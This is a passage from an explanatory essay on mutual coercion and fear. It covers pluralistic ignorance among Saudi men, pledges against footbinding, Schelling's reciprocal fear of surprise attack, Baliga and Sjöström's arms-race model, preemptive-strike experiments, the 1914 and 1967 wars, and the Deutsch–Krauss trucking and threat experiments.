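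The agents follow fixed thresholds and do not work out their best responses. Centola and colleagues also assumed that agents want to look sincere, so the simulation shows what that motive could lead to, not how common it is. The wine and text experiments are evidence that people have this motive, but none of the participants were part of a growing cascade.

### When people misjudge their neighbours

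A norm should be easier to escape if the feared punishment would never come. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. A group in this state can escape the norm by learning that most of its members reject it.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, anonymously surveyed 500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the others in his session. In the survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though the closest guess won a prize.

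The experimenters then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a five-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 23 per cent of the men who had not seen the figures and 32 per cent of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, the survey company reached most of the men again. The share of their wives who had applied for jobs outside the home had risen from 6 to 16 per cent, and the share who had interviewed for one from 1 to 6 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues found no significant change in how many wives worked outside the home, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

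In another experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between telephone interviewing from home and a better-paid version of the job in shopping malls. It told some of them, chosen at random, that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33 per cent chose the malls and 26 per cent turned up for the work, compared with 18 and 15 per cent of the others.

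Bursztyn and colleagues gave half the respondents in the national survey a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with, so that no one had to reveal a view on any single item. Estimated support was still 80 per cent, which suggests that the men were not just giving the answer they thought researchers wanted. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University that largely reproduced the underestimation. That survey found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family, so the misperception may not extend to every part of the norm.

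The experiment is about feared disapproval, but it didn't measure whether anyone would have punished the men. The information changed their choices without any agreement to act together, which suggests that a mistaken belief was the main obstacle for many of them. The information would probably have had less effect if their neighbours had been false enforcers, ready to condemn in public what they accepted in private, because a man who knew their true opinions could still have had good reason to fear being condemned. Not talking about the subject seems to help the mistaken belief persist. In another survey, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives judged others' opinions quite accurately, while those who rarely discussed it were far off.

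### Pledging together

Correcting beliefs can't help people who already judge each other correctly, as the armed villages do. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet because other families expected it of a bride. A family that stopped alone would have damaged its daughter's chances of marriage, even if every family wanted the custom to end. Reformers formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first one safe because it ensured that there would be husbands for the daughters. Mackie expected similar pledges to work against infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting.

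On this account footbinding was a *convention*, a practice that each family followed because the others did. It has the payoffs of an assurance game but needs no threats, because a groom's family that preferred bound feet was acting on its own wishes and didn't have to sacrifice anything to punish others. Footbinding is therefore evidence about how a group can leave a bad equilibrium together, but not about whether a pledge can overcome determined punishers. Against them, a pledge would need enough members to offset the punishment others could impose, as when the prisoners turn their dials down together.

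*Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (Efferson et al., 2015) disputes the view that families cut their daughters mainly to match other families. If that view were right, nearly everyone in a community should cut or nearly no one should. In the Sudanese communities studied, however, rates of cutting covered a wide range with no sharp divide, and families that cut lived alongside families that did not. A pledge by some families to stop cutting might therefore not lead the rest to stop.

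These data are evidence against a single threshold shared by all families, but they don't prove that families ignore each other. If families differ in how much pressure they can withstand, as the disbelievers in Centola's simulation do, a community can settle at a mixture even though every family pays attention to its neighbours. One village may also contain several circles of families who marry among themselves, each with its own custom.

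We also can't tell from rates of cutting whether the families who continue are afraid of punishment. Willer and colleagues list infibulation among the customs that people feel pressure to support despite private doubts, but their own experiments tested only opinions about wine and prose. The motive matters to reformers because a pledge can protect parents who would stop if others did, and those parents may be the first to join. Parents who value the practice for its own sake would have no reason to join unless a reformer changed their minds about cutting itself.

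## Attacking first out of fear of being attacked

Two parties who both prefer peace may each attack only to avoid being attacked. Schelling (1980) studied this *reciprocal fear of surprise attack* in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, using the example of a homeowner who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

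Neither man demands anything, so neither is making a threat like Alice's. Otherwise they are in the same position as the two armed villages, with shooting in place of threatening. Schelling wanted to know whether a small initial danger would grow as each man considered what the other feared, what the other thought he feared, and so on.

### Calculation and nerves

Schelling first tried giving each step in this chain its own probability. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks the homeowner wants to, P₃ the chance that he thinks the homeowner thinks he wants to, and so on. The chance that the burglar shoots is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which grows with each added term. Schelling rejected this approach because each term is a separate guess, unconnected to the others, and a player can make only as many guesses as he has time and stamina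 for.

Schelling then tried a game with fixed payoffs. Both men get 1 if neither shoots and 0 if both do. A man who shoots alone gets 0.5 and his victim gets −0.5. The belief threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), so each man should hold his fire if he thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Schelling also gave each man a probability, known to both, of shooting even when he had decided not to, whether by accident, through irrationality or because he secretly preferred to shoot.

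Suppose this probability is 20 per cent for both men. If both decide to hold their fire, each can expect 0.64. A man who shoots instead can expect only 0.4, so both hold their fire and the danger stays at 20 per cent each. If the probability is 80 per cent for both, each can expect 0.04 from holding fire and 0.1 from shooting, so both shoot. If only the burglar is at 80 per cent, the homeowner shoots in self-defence, and the burglar shoots too because he foresees this. The danger from each man therefore either stays at its starting level or rises to certainty, never to a level in between.

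Nervous people can escalate a standoff without choosing to. Suppose fright makes each of two armed men more likely to shoot against his own wishes, and each can see how frightened the other is. As one man becomes more likely to shoot, so does the other. Schelling thought this described the escalation he had in mind, but he considered it physiological because neither man is choosing the better of two strategies.

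Schelling's model also implies that a player can gain by making himself less dangerous. Suppose the burglar's probability of shooting for no good reason is 60 per cent and the homeowner's is 20 per cent. The homeowner can expect 0.2 from shooting and 0.12 from holding fire, so he shoots, the burglar foresees this, and both end up with 0. But the homeowner's 0.2 comes entirely from the chance of catching the burglar off guard. If the burglar could see that the homeowner was unable to surprise him, the homeowner would get 0 from shooting and 0.08 from holding fire, and both men would be better off. Schelling compared them to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, a government might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

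### How a few hostile agents can frighten everyone

Schelling's players knew each other's payoffs and chances of misbehaving. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped this assumption and found that fear could spread among perfectly rational players. In their model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but only the range of possible costs for the other. A few governments have such low costs that they would build whatever the other did. Others would build on the slightest suspicion that the other will, and they have that suspicion because the other might belong to the first group. The chance that these governments will build alarms those that are a little more peaceful, and so on.

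In a simplified version with numbers, agents from a large population meet in pairs, and each must decide whether to strike without knowing what its partner will do. An agent that strikes loses *c*, whatever its partner does. An agent that refrains loses *d* if its partner strikes and nothing if its partner also refrains. Values of *c* are spread evenly across the population from −0.02 to 0.98. A negative loss is a gain, so 2 per cent of the agents are hostile and will strike in any case. Each agent knows its own *c* but not its partner's.

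If a share *q* of the population strikes, an agent that refrains loses *dq* on average. It therefore strikes if its own *c* is less than *dq*. The share of agents with costs below *dq* is *dq* + 0.02, so the agents' expectations are correct only if

*q* = *dq* + 0.02, which gives *q* = 0.02/(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 0.9, 20 per cent of agents strike. They can reach this share through rounds of reasoning. Everyone knows that the hostile 2 per cent will strike, so an agent that refrains expects to lose at least 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Agents with costs between 0 and 0.018 therefore strike as well, which brings the share to 3.8 per cent. The expected loss is now 0.0342, and the share rises to 5.42 per cent. Each addition is nine-tenths of the one before, and the total approaches 20 per cent. When *d* is 1, every round adds another 2 percentage points until all agents strike.

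| Rounds of reasoning | Share striking, *d* = 0.9 | Share striking, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 20% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 40% |
| 50 | 19.9% | 100% |

At *d* = 0.9, each hostile agent leads nine others to strike, and 20 per cent of agents strike in total. That share climbs steeply as being struck becomes more harmful, reaching 40 per cent at 0.95, 67 per cent at 0.97 and 100 per cent from 0.98 upwards. So raising the harm from an attack by less than a tenth can turn a population where most agents refrain into one where everyone strikes.

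When everyone strikes, each agent loses 0.48 on average. If only the hostile agents struck and *d* were 1, an agent that refrained would lose 0.02 on average. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from agents that would have preferred to leave each other alone.

This trap is in one way worse than the villages' because the agents have no peaceful equilibrium to move to until they learn more about each other. Suppose two agents have costs of 0.3 and 0.6, and *d* is 1. If they knew each other's costs, they would be playing an assurance game, and both refraining would be an equilibrium. That equilibrium disappears because neither can rule out that the other is hostile, or frightened enough to act as if it were. Without it, the outcome doesn't strictly meet the definition of a mutually coercive equilibrium. The agents may not need to learn much, since Baliga and Sjöström point out that the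 fear can't spread if even one side's preferences are public knowledge.

For the fear to keep spreading, there must also always be agents who are only slightly harder to frighten than the last. If every agent who wasn't hostile had a cost above 0.1, a 2 per cent chance of being struck wouldn't lead any of them to strike, and the share who strike could stay at 2 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* requires that, for every cost *c*, the share of players with costs no higher than *c*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c*. If it holds, the only equilibrium is an arms race, however few hostile players there are. If it fails and the gain from arming alone is small enough, some governments can refrain from arming in equilibrium.

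The condition requires a good deal of uncertainty. Two governments that are nearly sure of each other's costs don't meet it, even if each allows for a small chance that the other is hostile. The model therefore suits rivals who know little about each other better than rivals who have dealt with each other for decades.

### Whether talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern of messages that works even though the messages bind nobody. This is surprising because every player wants the other to refrain, whatever it plans to do itself, so a hostile government would claim to be peaceful just as a peaceful one would.

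Each government announces "Dove" or "Hawk". The most peaceful governments say Dove, as do the truly hostile ones, which hope to catch the other side unarmed. Those in between, which would arm on a slight suspicion but would rather not, say Hawk. If both governments say Hawk, neither arms, because each has revealed that it isn't truly hostile. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, only a truly hostile government arms.

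In the numerical example with *d* = 1, this works if the agents with costs between 0 and about 0.021 say Hawk. An agent at the upper end of this range loses about 0.02 on average with either message. If it says Hawk, it has to strike whenever it meets a Dove, which is nearly always. If it says Dove, it can usually refrain but runs a 2 per cent risk of meeting a hostile agent. Agents with higher costs therefore prefer to say Dove, while those with lower costs prefer to say Hawk. (The hostile agents gain nothing extra from an unarmed victim in this simplified version, so they don't mind which they say.) The Doves now include nobody who is easily frightened, so fear doesn't spread among them. In total, about 6 per cent of agents strike, whereas all of them did when they couldn't talk.

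Players can also ignore the messages, and if each expects the other to ignore them, talking changes nothing. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of these strategies. Winston Churchill sent a sincere Dove message when he proposed that Britain and Germany stop building warships for a year, but Germany rejected the proposal. Hitler was an insincere Dove when he agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's.

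Humera Khan tested the model in an experiment at the University of Birmingham, reported in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (2017). In the experiment, 160 people each played once against an anonymous partner, with 40 people in each of four versions. The computer assigned each player to be aggressive with a probability of 10 per cent, fairly aggressive with 40 per cent or normal with 50 per cent. Without communication, 22 of the 40 players chose the aggressive option when the multiplier condition failed and 26 did so when it held, a difference that could be due to chance. When players could first exchange written messages, only 3 of the 40 players in each version chose it.

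Talking had a very large effect, but the players wrote whatever they liked, so the result doesn't show that they separated into Hawks and Doves. The test of spreading fear was weak because, even in the version meant to satisfy the multiplier condition, a normal player who expected all the aggressive and fairly aggressive players, but no one else, to choose the aggressive option would have expected the same payoff from either choice. The players therefore had little reason to continue the chain to its end.

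Talking about intentions can't remove every fear of attack. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three problems, using ancient Sparta and Athens as examples. Sparta might have been unsure what the Athenian leaders wanted, which is mistrust. It might have taken a rash act by a junior Athenian commander for Athenian policy, which is misperception. Or Athens might have thought that Sparta saw the Athenian naval buildup as normal when Sparta saw it as aggression, which is misunderstanding. Baliga and Sjöström's messages address mistrust. They would not have helped Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screen showed five American missiles on their way in 1983. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) recounts that he decided it was a false alarm and didn't report it, and later said he had guessed.

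### Fear, spite and greed in the laboratory

A person who strikes first may be afraid, but may also want to hurt the other person or take something from them. In wars these motives are usually mixed. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduces a game that separates them.

Two strangers sit at computers in separate compartments, each with 1,500 yen. Either can press a button within a set time. The first to press it pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Pressing never earns money, so greed can't be the motive. A player might still press out of spite, because pressing first leaves them with 1,400 yen and the other with 500.

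About half the players attacked. In another version, only one of the two players had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear but could still attack out of spite. Only 1 of 26 players in that position did. The difference also makes it unlikely that people attacked just out of boredom or curiosity, since they could press a button in both versions.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the two-button game with 176 students at Hokkaido University. Each student had 1,000 yen, and the victim of an attack lost 500. Thirty-four students (19 per cent) attacked. Afterwards, the students rated how satisfied they would be with different outcomes. Of the 34 attackers, 17 preferred mutual restraint to a successful attack, 12 liked both equally, and 5 preferred the attack. The attackers had also worried more than the others that their partner would press first. People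 may answer such questions in ways that justify what they did, but the one-button version also suggests that fear motivated attacks, and it doesn't rely on self-reports.

In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments, Simunovic argues that players had no reason to expect the other person to want to attack. But a player might reasonably have expected the other to attack out of fear, without wanting to. Assuming that each player is equally likely to be first when both try to press, attacking in the original game earns more on average than waiting if the other player is more than 18 per cent likely to attack. About half of the players attacked, so the attackers judged correctly, and other players' fear justified their own. In the 2017 game, the threshold is 33 per cent under the same assumption. Only 19 per cent attacked, so the attackers would have earned more on average by waiting.

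Both experiments also tested whether people are more likely to attack outsiders. The experimenters grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In the 2017 game, 19.3 per cent of players attacked whether their partner was from their own group or the other one. In the earlier study, the rates were 29 and 32 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups with a real history may behave differently. When students from China, Japan and the United States played the game, the Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

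Attacks were more common in a longer game, described in Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014). Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost everything earned so far and most of what they could have earned later, and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. They found no sign of pure spite but a strong fear of it. Abbink, Dong and Huang report that up to 80 per cent of players struck, although nobody could make money by doing so. Pairs who came to trust each other were much less hostile.

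Nir Halevy of Stanford doubts that fear is the main cause. He measured fear, anger, disgust, happiness and hope, and found that only hope affected pre-emptive attacks. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises his conclusion as being that people strike first because they lack hope. This contradicts the idea that attackers must *feel* afraid. They may still expect to be attacked, since a hopeful player presumably thinks the other is more likely to hold back. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, in *What Makes People Go to War?*, also attribute pre-emptive attacks between groups to defensive intentions.

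Governments are seldom in quite the same position as the players in most of these games, who were strangers, couldn't talk to each other, had only seconds or minutes to decide, and faced no blame from anyone outside the game.

### 1914 and 1967

Political scientists have often attributed the First World War to reciprocal fear. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after the murder of the heir to its throne. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could bring its whole army into action, so German generals regarded each day of Russian mobilisation as a day lost. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. In a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, Jervis argued that the continental powers all believed striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even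 a government content with the status quo would feel pressed to attack.

On this reading, the governments' aims didn't have to change during the 1914 crisis. Slantchev's *Military Threats* describes a leader who strikes once he believes the chance of being attacked is above 50 per cent. News can push him past that threshold without changing what he wants. Mobilisation was news of this kind. Russian ministers urged the tsar to mobilise because they had come to think war with Germany was unavoidable and didn't want to be unprepared. Russia's mobilisation then gave Germany the same reason to hurry.

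Historians dispute how much of the war this explains. A *pre-emptive* attack forestalls one the attacker thinks is imminent, whereas a *preventive* attack starts a war now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, had been arguing for a preventive war. In 1912 he told the Kaiser that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better", and by 1914 he was worried that Russia would finish rearming within a few years. The German historian Fritz Fischer, in *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), argued that Germany's leaders had encouraged Austria and knowingly risked a general war to dominate Europe. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility much more widely among the governments involved.

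In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg disputed the idea that military timetables had left politicians no choice about going to war. He argued that the Russian leaders knew that mobilisation would mean war with Germany when they ordered it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Germany would appear to be defending itself, and a government that cared only about striking first would not have waited for that.

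The difference matters because a frightened government and an ambitious one need different treatment. If Fischer was right, German leaders resembled the hostile 2 per cent in the example, and no promise of Russian restraint would have stopped them. If they wanted a preventive war, they feared the army Russia would have by 1917, so a promise not to attack in August 1914 would not have reassured them. Reciprocal fear explains the rush to war in the last few days better than it explains the crisis itself, which began when Austria attacked a much weaker country that was not about to attack it.

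The Six-Day War of 1967 fits the idea more closely. In mid-May the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into the Sinai desert, told the United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 30 May, Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt. Israel had called up its reserves and couldn't keep so many workers under arms for long. On the morning of 5 June its air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Waiting is dangerous when moving first gives such a large advantage. Each side had some reason for its fear. According to Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002), Egyptian commanders had planned to attack on 27 May, but Nasser called it off.

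But Israel may not have believed that an attack was coming. On 26 May, President Lyndon Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister that American intelligence didn't expect Egypt to attack soon, and that Israel would win easily if it did. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Israel also wanted to reopen the straits and restore its ability to deter its neighbours, and neither aim depended on Egypt being about to attack.

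### Why such wars are rare

Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, examined wars between states since 1816 and looked for those that began because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. Out of several dozen wars, he found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War. Historians dispute the motives in at least two of these, so the true number may be lower.

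The count is strong evidence against the view that tense and heavily armed rivals are always close to attacking each other out of fear. It doesn't show how dangerous a crisis is once both sides see an advantage in striking first, because it covers only wars and leaves out crises that ended peacefully. It also doesn't measure the effects of fear short of war, which can include two governments arming against each other for decades at ruinous expense.

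Reiter's main explanation is that a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, was almost certain that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She still refused to authorise a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she expected to need American help.

A small penalty of this kind can have a large effect. In the example with *d* = 1, everyone strikes. If outsiders impose an extra cost of 0.03 on any agent that strikes, the costs of striking run from 0.01 to 1.01. Nobody then gains from an unprovoked attack, so the first round of fear never starts and no one strikes. Such a small penalty is enough because the hostile agents had at most 0.02 to gain. It would take a much heavier penalty to deter a government that expected to win territory or destroy a rival.

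Fear also weakens, even if neither side disarms, when the victim of a first strike can still hit back. The superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines for this reason, since an attacker couldn't find and destroy them all at once. Each superpower then had less to gain from striking first and less to lose by waiting to confirm a doubtful warning.

Abbink, Dong and Huang studied these conditions in a game of 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player could buy one "rocket" for an Australian dollar, and in any round could pay 1.50 to strike. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost everything earned so far and nine-tenths of any later earnings. If the players had equal numbers, a strike ruined them both. Strikes were far more common when one player began with half a rocket more than the other, so that they could never be equal. They were much less common when players couldn't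 see each other's rockets, presumably because no one could be sure of being ahead. However, hiding the rockets did not significantly reduce purchases. Letting the players trade reduced the risk of a strike, but not necessarily the spending on arms.

Military power can make a frightened opponent either more aggressive or more cautious. In the model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if fighting does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a player who expects the other to be aggressive has more reason to back down, as in the game of Chicken. Forces that can survive a first strike make the second case more likely, because they make war more destructive and reduce the advantage of starting it. Rivals then have less reason to attack in a panic, but more reason to look for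 ways to make each other yield.

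## The trucking experiment: bargaining when both sides can threaten

In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss asked whether two people who need the same road, and may each want the other to give way, do better or worse when they can threaten each other. Pairs of women played a game in which they ran rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), each woman began with 4 dollars and earned 60 cents each time her truck reached the far side of the map, minus 1 cent for every second the trip took.

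The main road was so narrow that only one truck could pass at a time. If the trucks met, neither could go on until one backed up. Each player could take a long, winding road instead, but lost 10 cents on every trip that way.

Suppose the main road takes 30 seconds when it is clear, and the truck that goes second has to wait 15 seconds. The first player then earns 30 cents and the second 15, so the pair makes 45 cents a round and can split that evenly over time by taking turns going first. If the trucks meet head-on, each second of waiting costs the pair 2 cents. After 23 seconds they have lost their whole profit, and after 33 they would have done better on the long roads. As in Chicken, each player wants the other to back up, but would rather back up herself than wait forever.

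Some pairs had no gates. In others, Acme controlled a gate on the main road. If Bolt tried to use the road, Acme could close the gate, force Bolt to back up, then reopen it and drive through. In a third set of pairs, both players had gates.

Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average both players made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players did worse, though Acme lost less than Bolt. When both had gates, they got into long standoffs in the middle of the road, and each did worse than when only Acme had one.

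If the players had known these average results and could have chosen beforehand whether to have a gate, both should have turned it down, whatever they expected of each other. Acme did worse when only she had a gate than when neither player did, and Bolt lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both did. In the villages' assurance game, by contrast, a village that disarms alone is worse off. So the players were not in an equilibrium where each needed a gate because the other had one. If they were trapped, it was because of how they used the gates once they had them.

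### Why a second gate made things worse

Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, sets out two assumptions behind the experiment. The first is that people whose interests conflict will use a threat if they have one, especially if the conflict is intense. The second is that threatened people will see the other side as hostile and will resist or make threats of their own.

Acme may close her gate only to stop Bolt from taking the road first, but Bolt may see this as an attempt to push her aside. If Bolt then closes her own gate, neither truck can get through. Both players lose money, but whoever reopens her gate first lets the other go ahead, so each has a reason to hold out if she thinks the other is about to give in.

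Ramsey believes the results supported both assumptions, but we can't tell from earnings alone what the players were thinking. The pairs with one gate are more informative, because Acme had no gate to fear and these pairs still did worse than pairs without gates. Fear of the other player's gate therefore can't explain all the harm. (The one-button version of the first-strike game ruled out fear in the same way.) Acme may still have feared that Bolt would sit in the road and refuse to move. The extra losses with two gates could have come from players expecting to be blocked or from their anger at having been blocked.

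Some later experiments in Ramsey's review suggest that pride played a part. Brown (1968) found that bargainers who lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat. A player who only wanted to predict her opponent's next move would have had less reason to care who was watching. Hornstein (1965) found that pairs earned more when the possible threats were small and unequal. Yet players made fewer threats as they became more equal, so the number of threats doesn't reliably show how much damage they do. Perhaps weak players give in to threats that equals would resist.

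### When talking helped

In the original experiment, the players might have done badly because they had no good way to reach an agreement. Deutsch and Krauss reported further experiments in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (1962). In one of them, according to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), the players could talk through headphones, but this made no significant difference to their earnings.

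*The Face of Bargaining* compares optional and compulsory talking in a two-person bargaining game. Players who were free to talk did no better than players who couldn't. Compulsory talking helped only when just one player could make threats, and not when both could. The paper discusses these results partly in terms of the players' need to keep "face", which can make it hard to back down even when both sides would gain.

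In a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Deutsch that Ramsey reviews, players did better if they had been taught to make fair proposals. Talking helped more after a deadlock than before one, perhaps because by then the players had seen how much they could lose in a standoff.

This is quite different from Khan's experiment on spreading fear, in which written messages nearly ended aggression. Most of Khan's players had little reason to be aggressive if they expected their partners to show restraint, so reassurance could solve most of their problem. In the trucking game, two players who trust each other completely still have to settle who goes first. They can use talk to propose taking turns, but also to insist on going first.

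### Imaginary money and gates as signals

The players' winnings were imaginary, which may have made them more willing to sit in a standoff. Each second cost both players the same amount, so waiting was a loss for a player who wanted to take money home, but not for one who only wanted to finish ahead of her opponent.

Gallo (1966) ran a version of the game with real money and, according to *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy*, found that pairs playing for money cooperated more than pairs playing for imaginary points. In that paper's own experiment, which used a modified prisoner's dilemma, players in one of the two groups returned their partners' cooperation or competition only when playing for money. If this holds more widely, games with imaginary stakes are a poor way to study mutual expectations, since players may respond less to each other when nothing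 real is at stake.

Players who want to take turns can also close a gate briefly to show whose turn it is, so a closed gate may not be a threat. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, citing the psychologist Harold Kelley and others, notes that many players learned to deal with the gates and earned more as the game went on. They may have been learning to read each other's signals. But pairs with gates did worse than pairs without, which suggests that the gates were not useful as signals from the start.

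Ramsey reports that Kelley (1965) also stressed how legitimate a threat seems and the need behind it. By 1973 Deutsch himself had accepted that threats don't always do harm. The threats in his early experiments probably seemed illegitimate, but people may accept a threat from someone with higher status or a greater need.

The experiment still shows that the power to block each other can make it harder for strangers to share a road, and that giving this power to both can be worse than giving it to one. It is weaker evidence about how much people would lose if real money were at stake, or if they had dealt with each other for a long time. It also doesn't show that the players were stuck in a stable trap, since many were getting out of it.

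### Threats in words

A gate allows a player to make a threat and to carry it out. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, separated the two by giving every pair the same means of punishment but letting only some pairs send messages. The 294 participants, recruited at Virginia Tech, played 20 rounds with changing partners and were paid for one round chosen at random.

In one version of the game, the first player can share 20 dollars by taking 7 and leaving 13, or grab 17 and leave 3. If she grabs, the second player can accept the 3 dollars or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money will accept, so the first player should grab. In other versions, punishing costs the second player between 1 and 5 dollars. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a message, and 54 per cent of these messages contained a threat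 to punish.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| First players who shared | 41% | 58% |
| Second players who punished a grab | 30% | 30% |
| All games that ended in punishment | 18% | 13% |

The threats worked. In the simpler form of the game, 66 per cent of first players shared after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. Second players punished 43 per cent of the time after a failed threat and 18 per cent of the time after other messages.

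Dufwenberg and colleagues conclude that threats lead to more costly punishment. But the second players chose their own messages, and those already inclined to punish may have been more likely to threaten. The overall rate of punishment after a grab was the same with and without messages, which is what we would expect if the messages only showed which players would have punished anyway.

Dufwenberg and colleagues reply that these rates include only the games in which the first player grabbed, and that messages changed which games those were. So they also asked all the second players beforehand how likely they were to punish. In the simpler game, the average answer was 38 per cent without messages and 45 per cent with them. This supports their view, though someone who has just sent a threat may not want to admit that it was a bluff. First players who could receive messages took the threats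 more seriously, putting the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average.

Messages raised the pair's combined earnings by 1.05 dollars a game. This is consistent with the trucking experiment, because Deutsch and Krauss varied the players' power to harm each other, whereas Dufwenberg and colleagues varied only what players could say about it. Every game was worth 20 dollars to the pair unless it ended in punishment, so no pair would have lost anything if nobody had been able to punish. In fact, pairs lost an average of about 3.60 dollars a game without messages and 2.50 with them. The power to punish therefore lowered joint earnings here too, and threats recovered part of the loss by persuading more first players to share.

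The second players gained from the messages and the first players lost. This is one-sided deterrence, not a mutually coercive equilibrium.

### Anger or expectation

Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the punishment to a kind of anger that depends on surprise. They define a player's *frustration* as the amount by which her expected earnings exceed the most she can still get. She values an outcome at her own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how readily she gets angry.

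A second player who was sure of getting 13 dollars, and can now get at most 3, has a frustration of 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to her, and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If she had expected the grab, her frustration would be 0, and she would accept the 3 dollars whatever her temper. Sending a threat can make her more confident that the first player will share, so that a grab frustrates her more. This can make her threat credible without a device like Alice's wired button.

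This suggests that expectations can help tell fear from anger, because frightened people attack when they expect bad treatment, while people who are angry in this sense punish because they expected better. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, an earlier draft on the same experiment, checked what the second players had expected. Among those whose partners grabbed, the odds of punishing were about four times as high for a player who had been certain of a share as for one who had been certain of a grab, which fits anger. But the link disappeared once the analysis included players' own earlier estimates of how likely they were to punish. Players who had already decided to punish may have expected a share because they thought the threat would deter their partners from grabbing.

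Other experiments reviewed in the draft had mixed results. Persson (2018) found that unexpected losses upset people but didn't change their behaviour, so people may get angry only when they have someone to blame. Aina and colleagues (2018) found that people with high expectations punished low offers when they responded in the moment, but not when they had to decide their response in advance. In Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), people carried out only one of the five threats that were tested, but five is too few to tell us much.

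Mutual anger may also be harder to sustain than mutual fear. Suppose the first player resents a threat so much that she grabs to hurt the second, even though she expects to be punished. If the second player expects this, the grab doesn't surprise her, so she isn't angry and takes her 3 dollars, which means the first player was wrong to expect punishment. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that their game has no equilibrium of this kind, at least if the players don't randomise. Expecting an attack increases fear of it but reduces this kind of anger. A long feud would therefore need new surprises, or a resentment that doesn't depend on surprise.

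Experimenters could test the same distinction in the trucking game by asking each player before every trip whether she expected the other to block her. If fear was the main cause, players who expected to be blocked would close their gates more often, even on the first trip. If anger was the main cause, players would close their gates mostly after being blocked, and most often when they had expected a clear road. Experimenters could also make some players decide before each trip when to close their gates. Fear would still give these players a reason to plan a closure, but anger would have less chance to influence their choice.

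## How the United States and the Soviet Union wound down mutual threats

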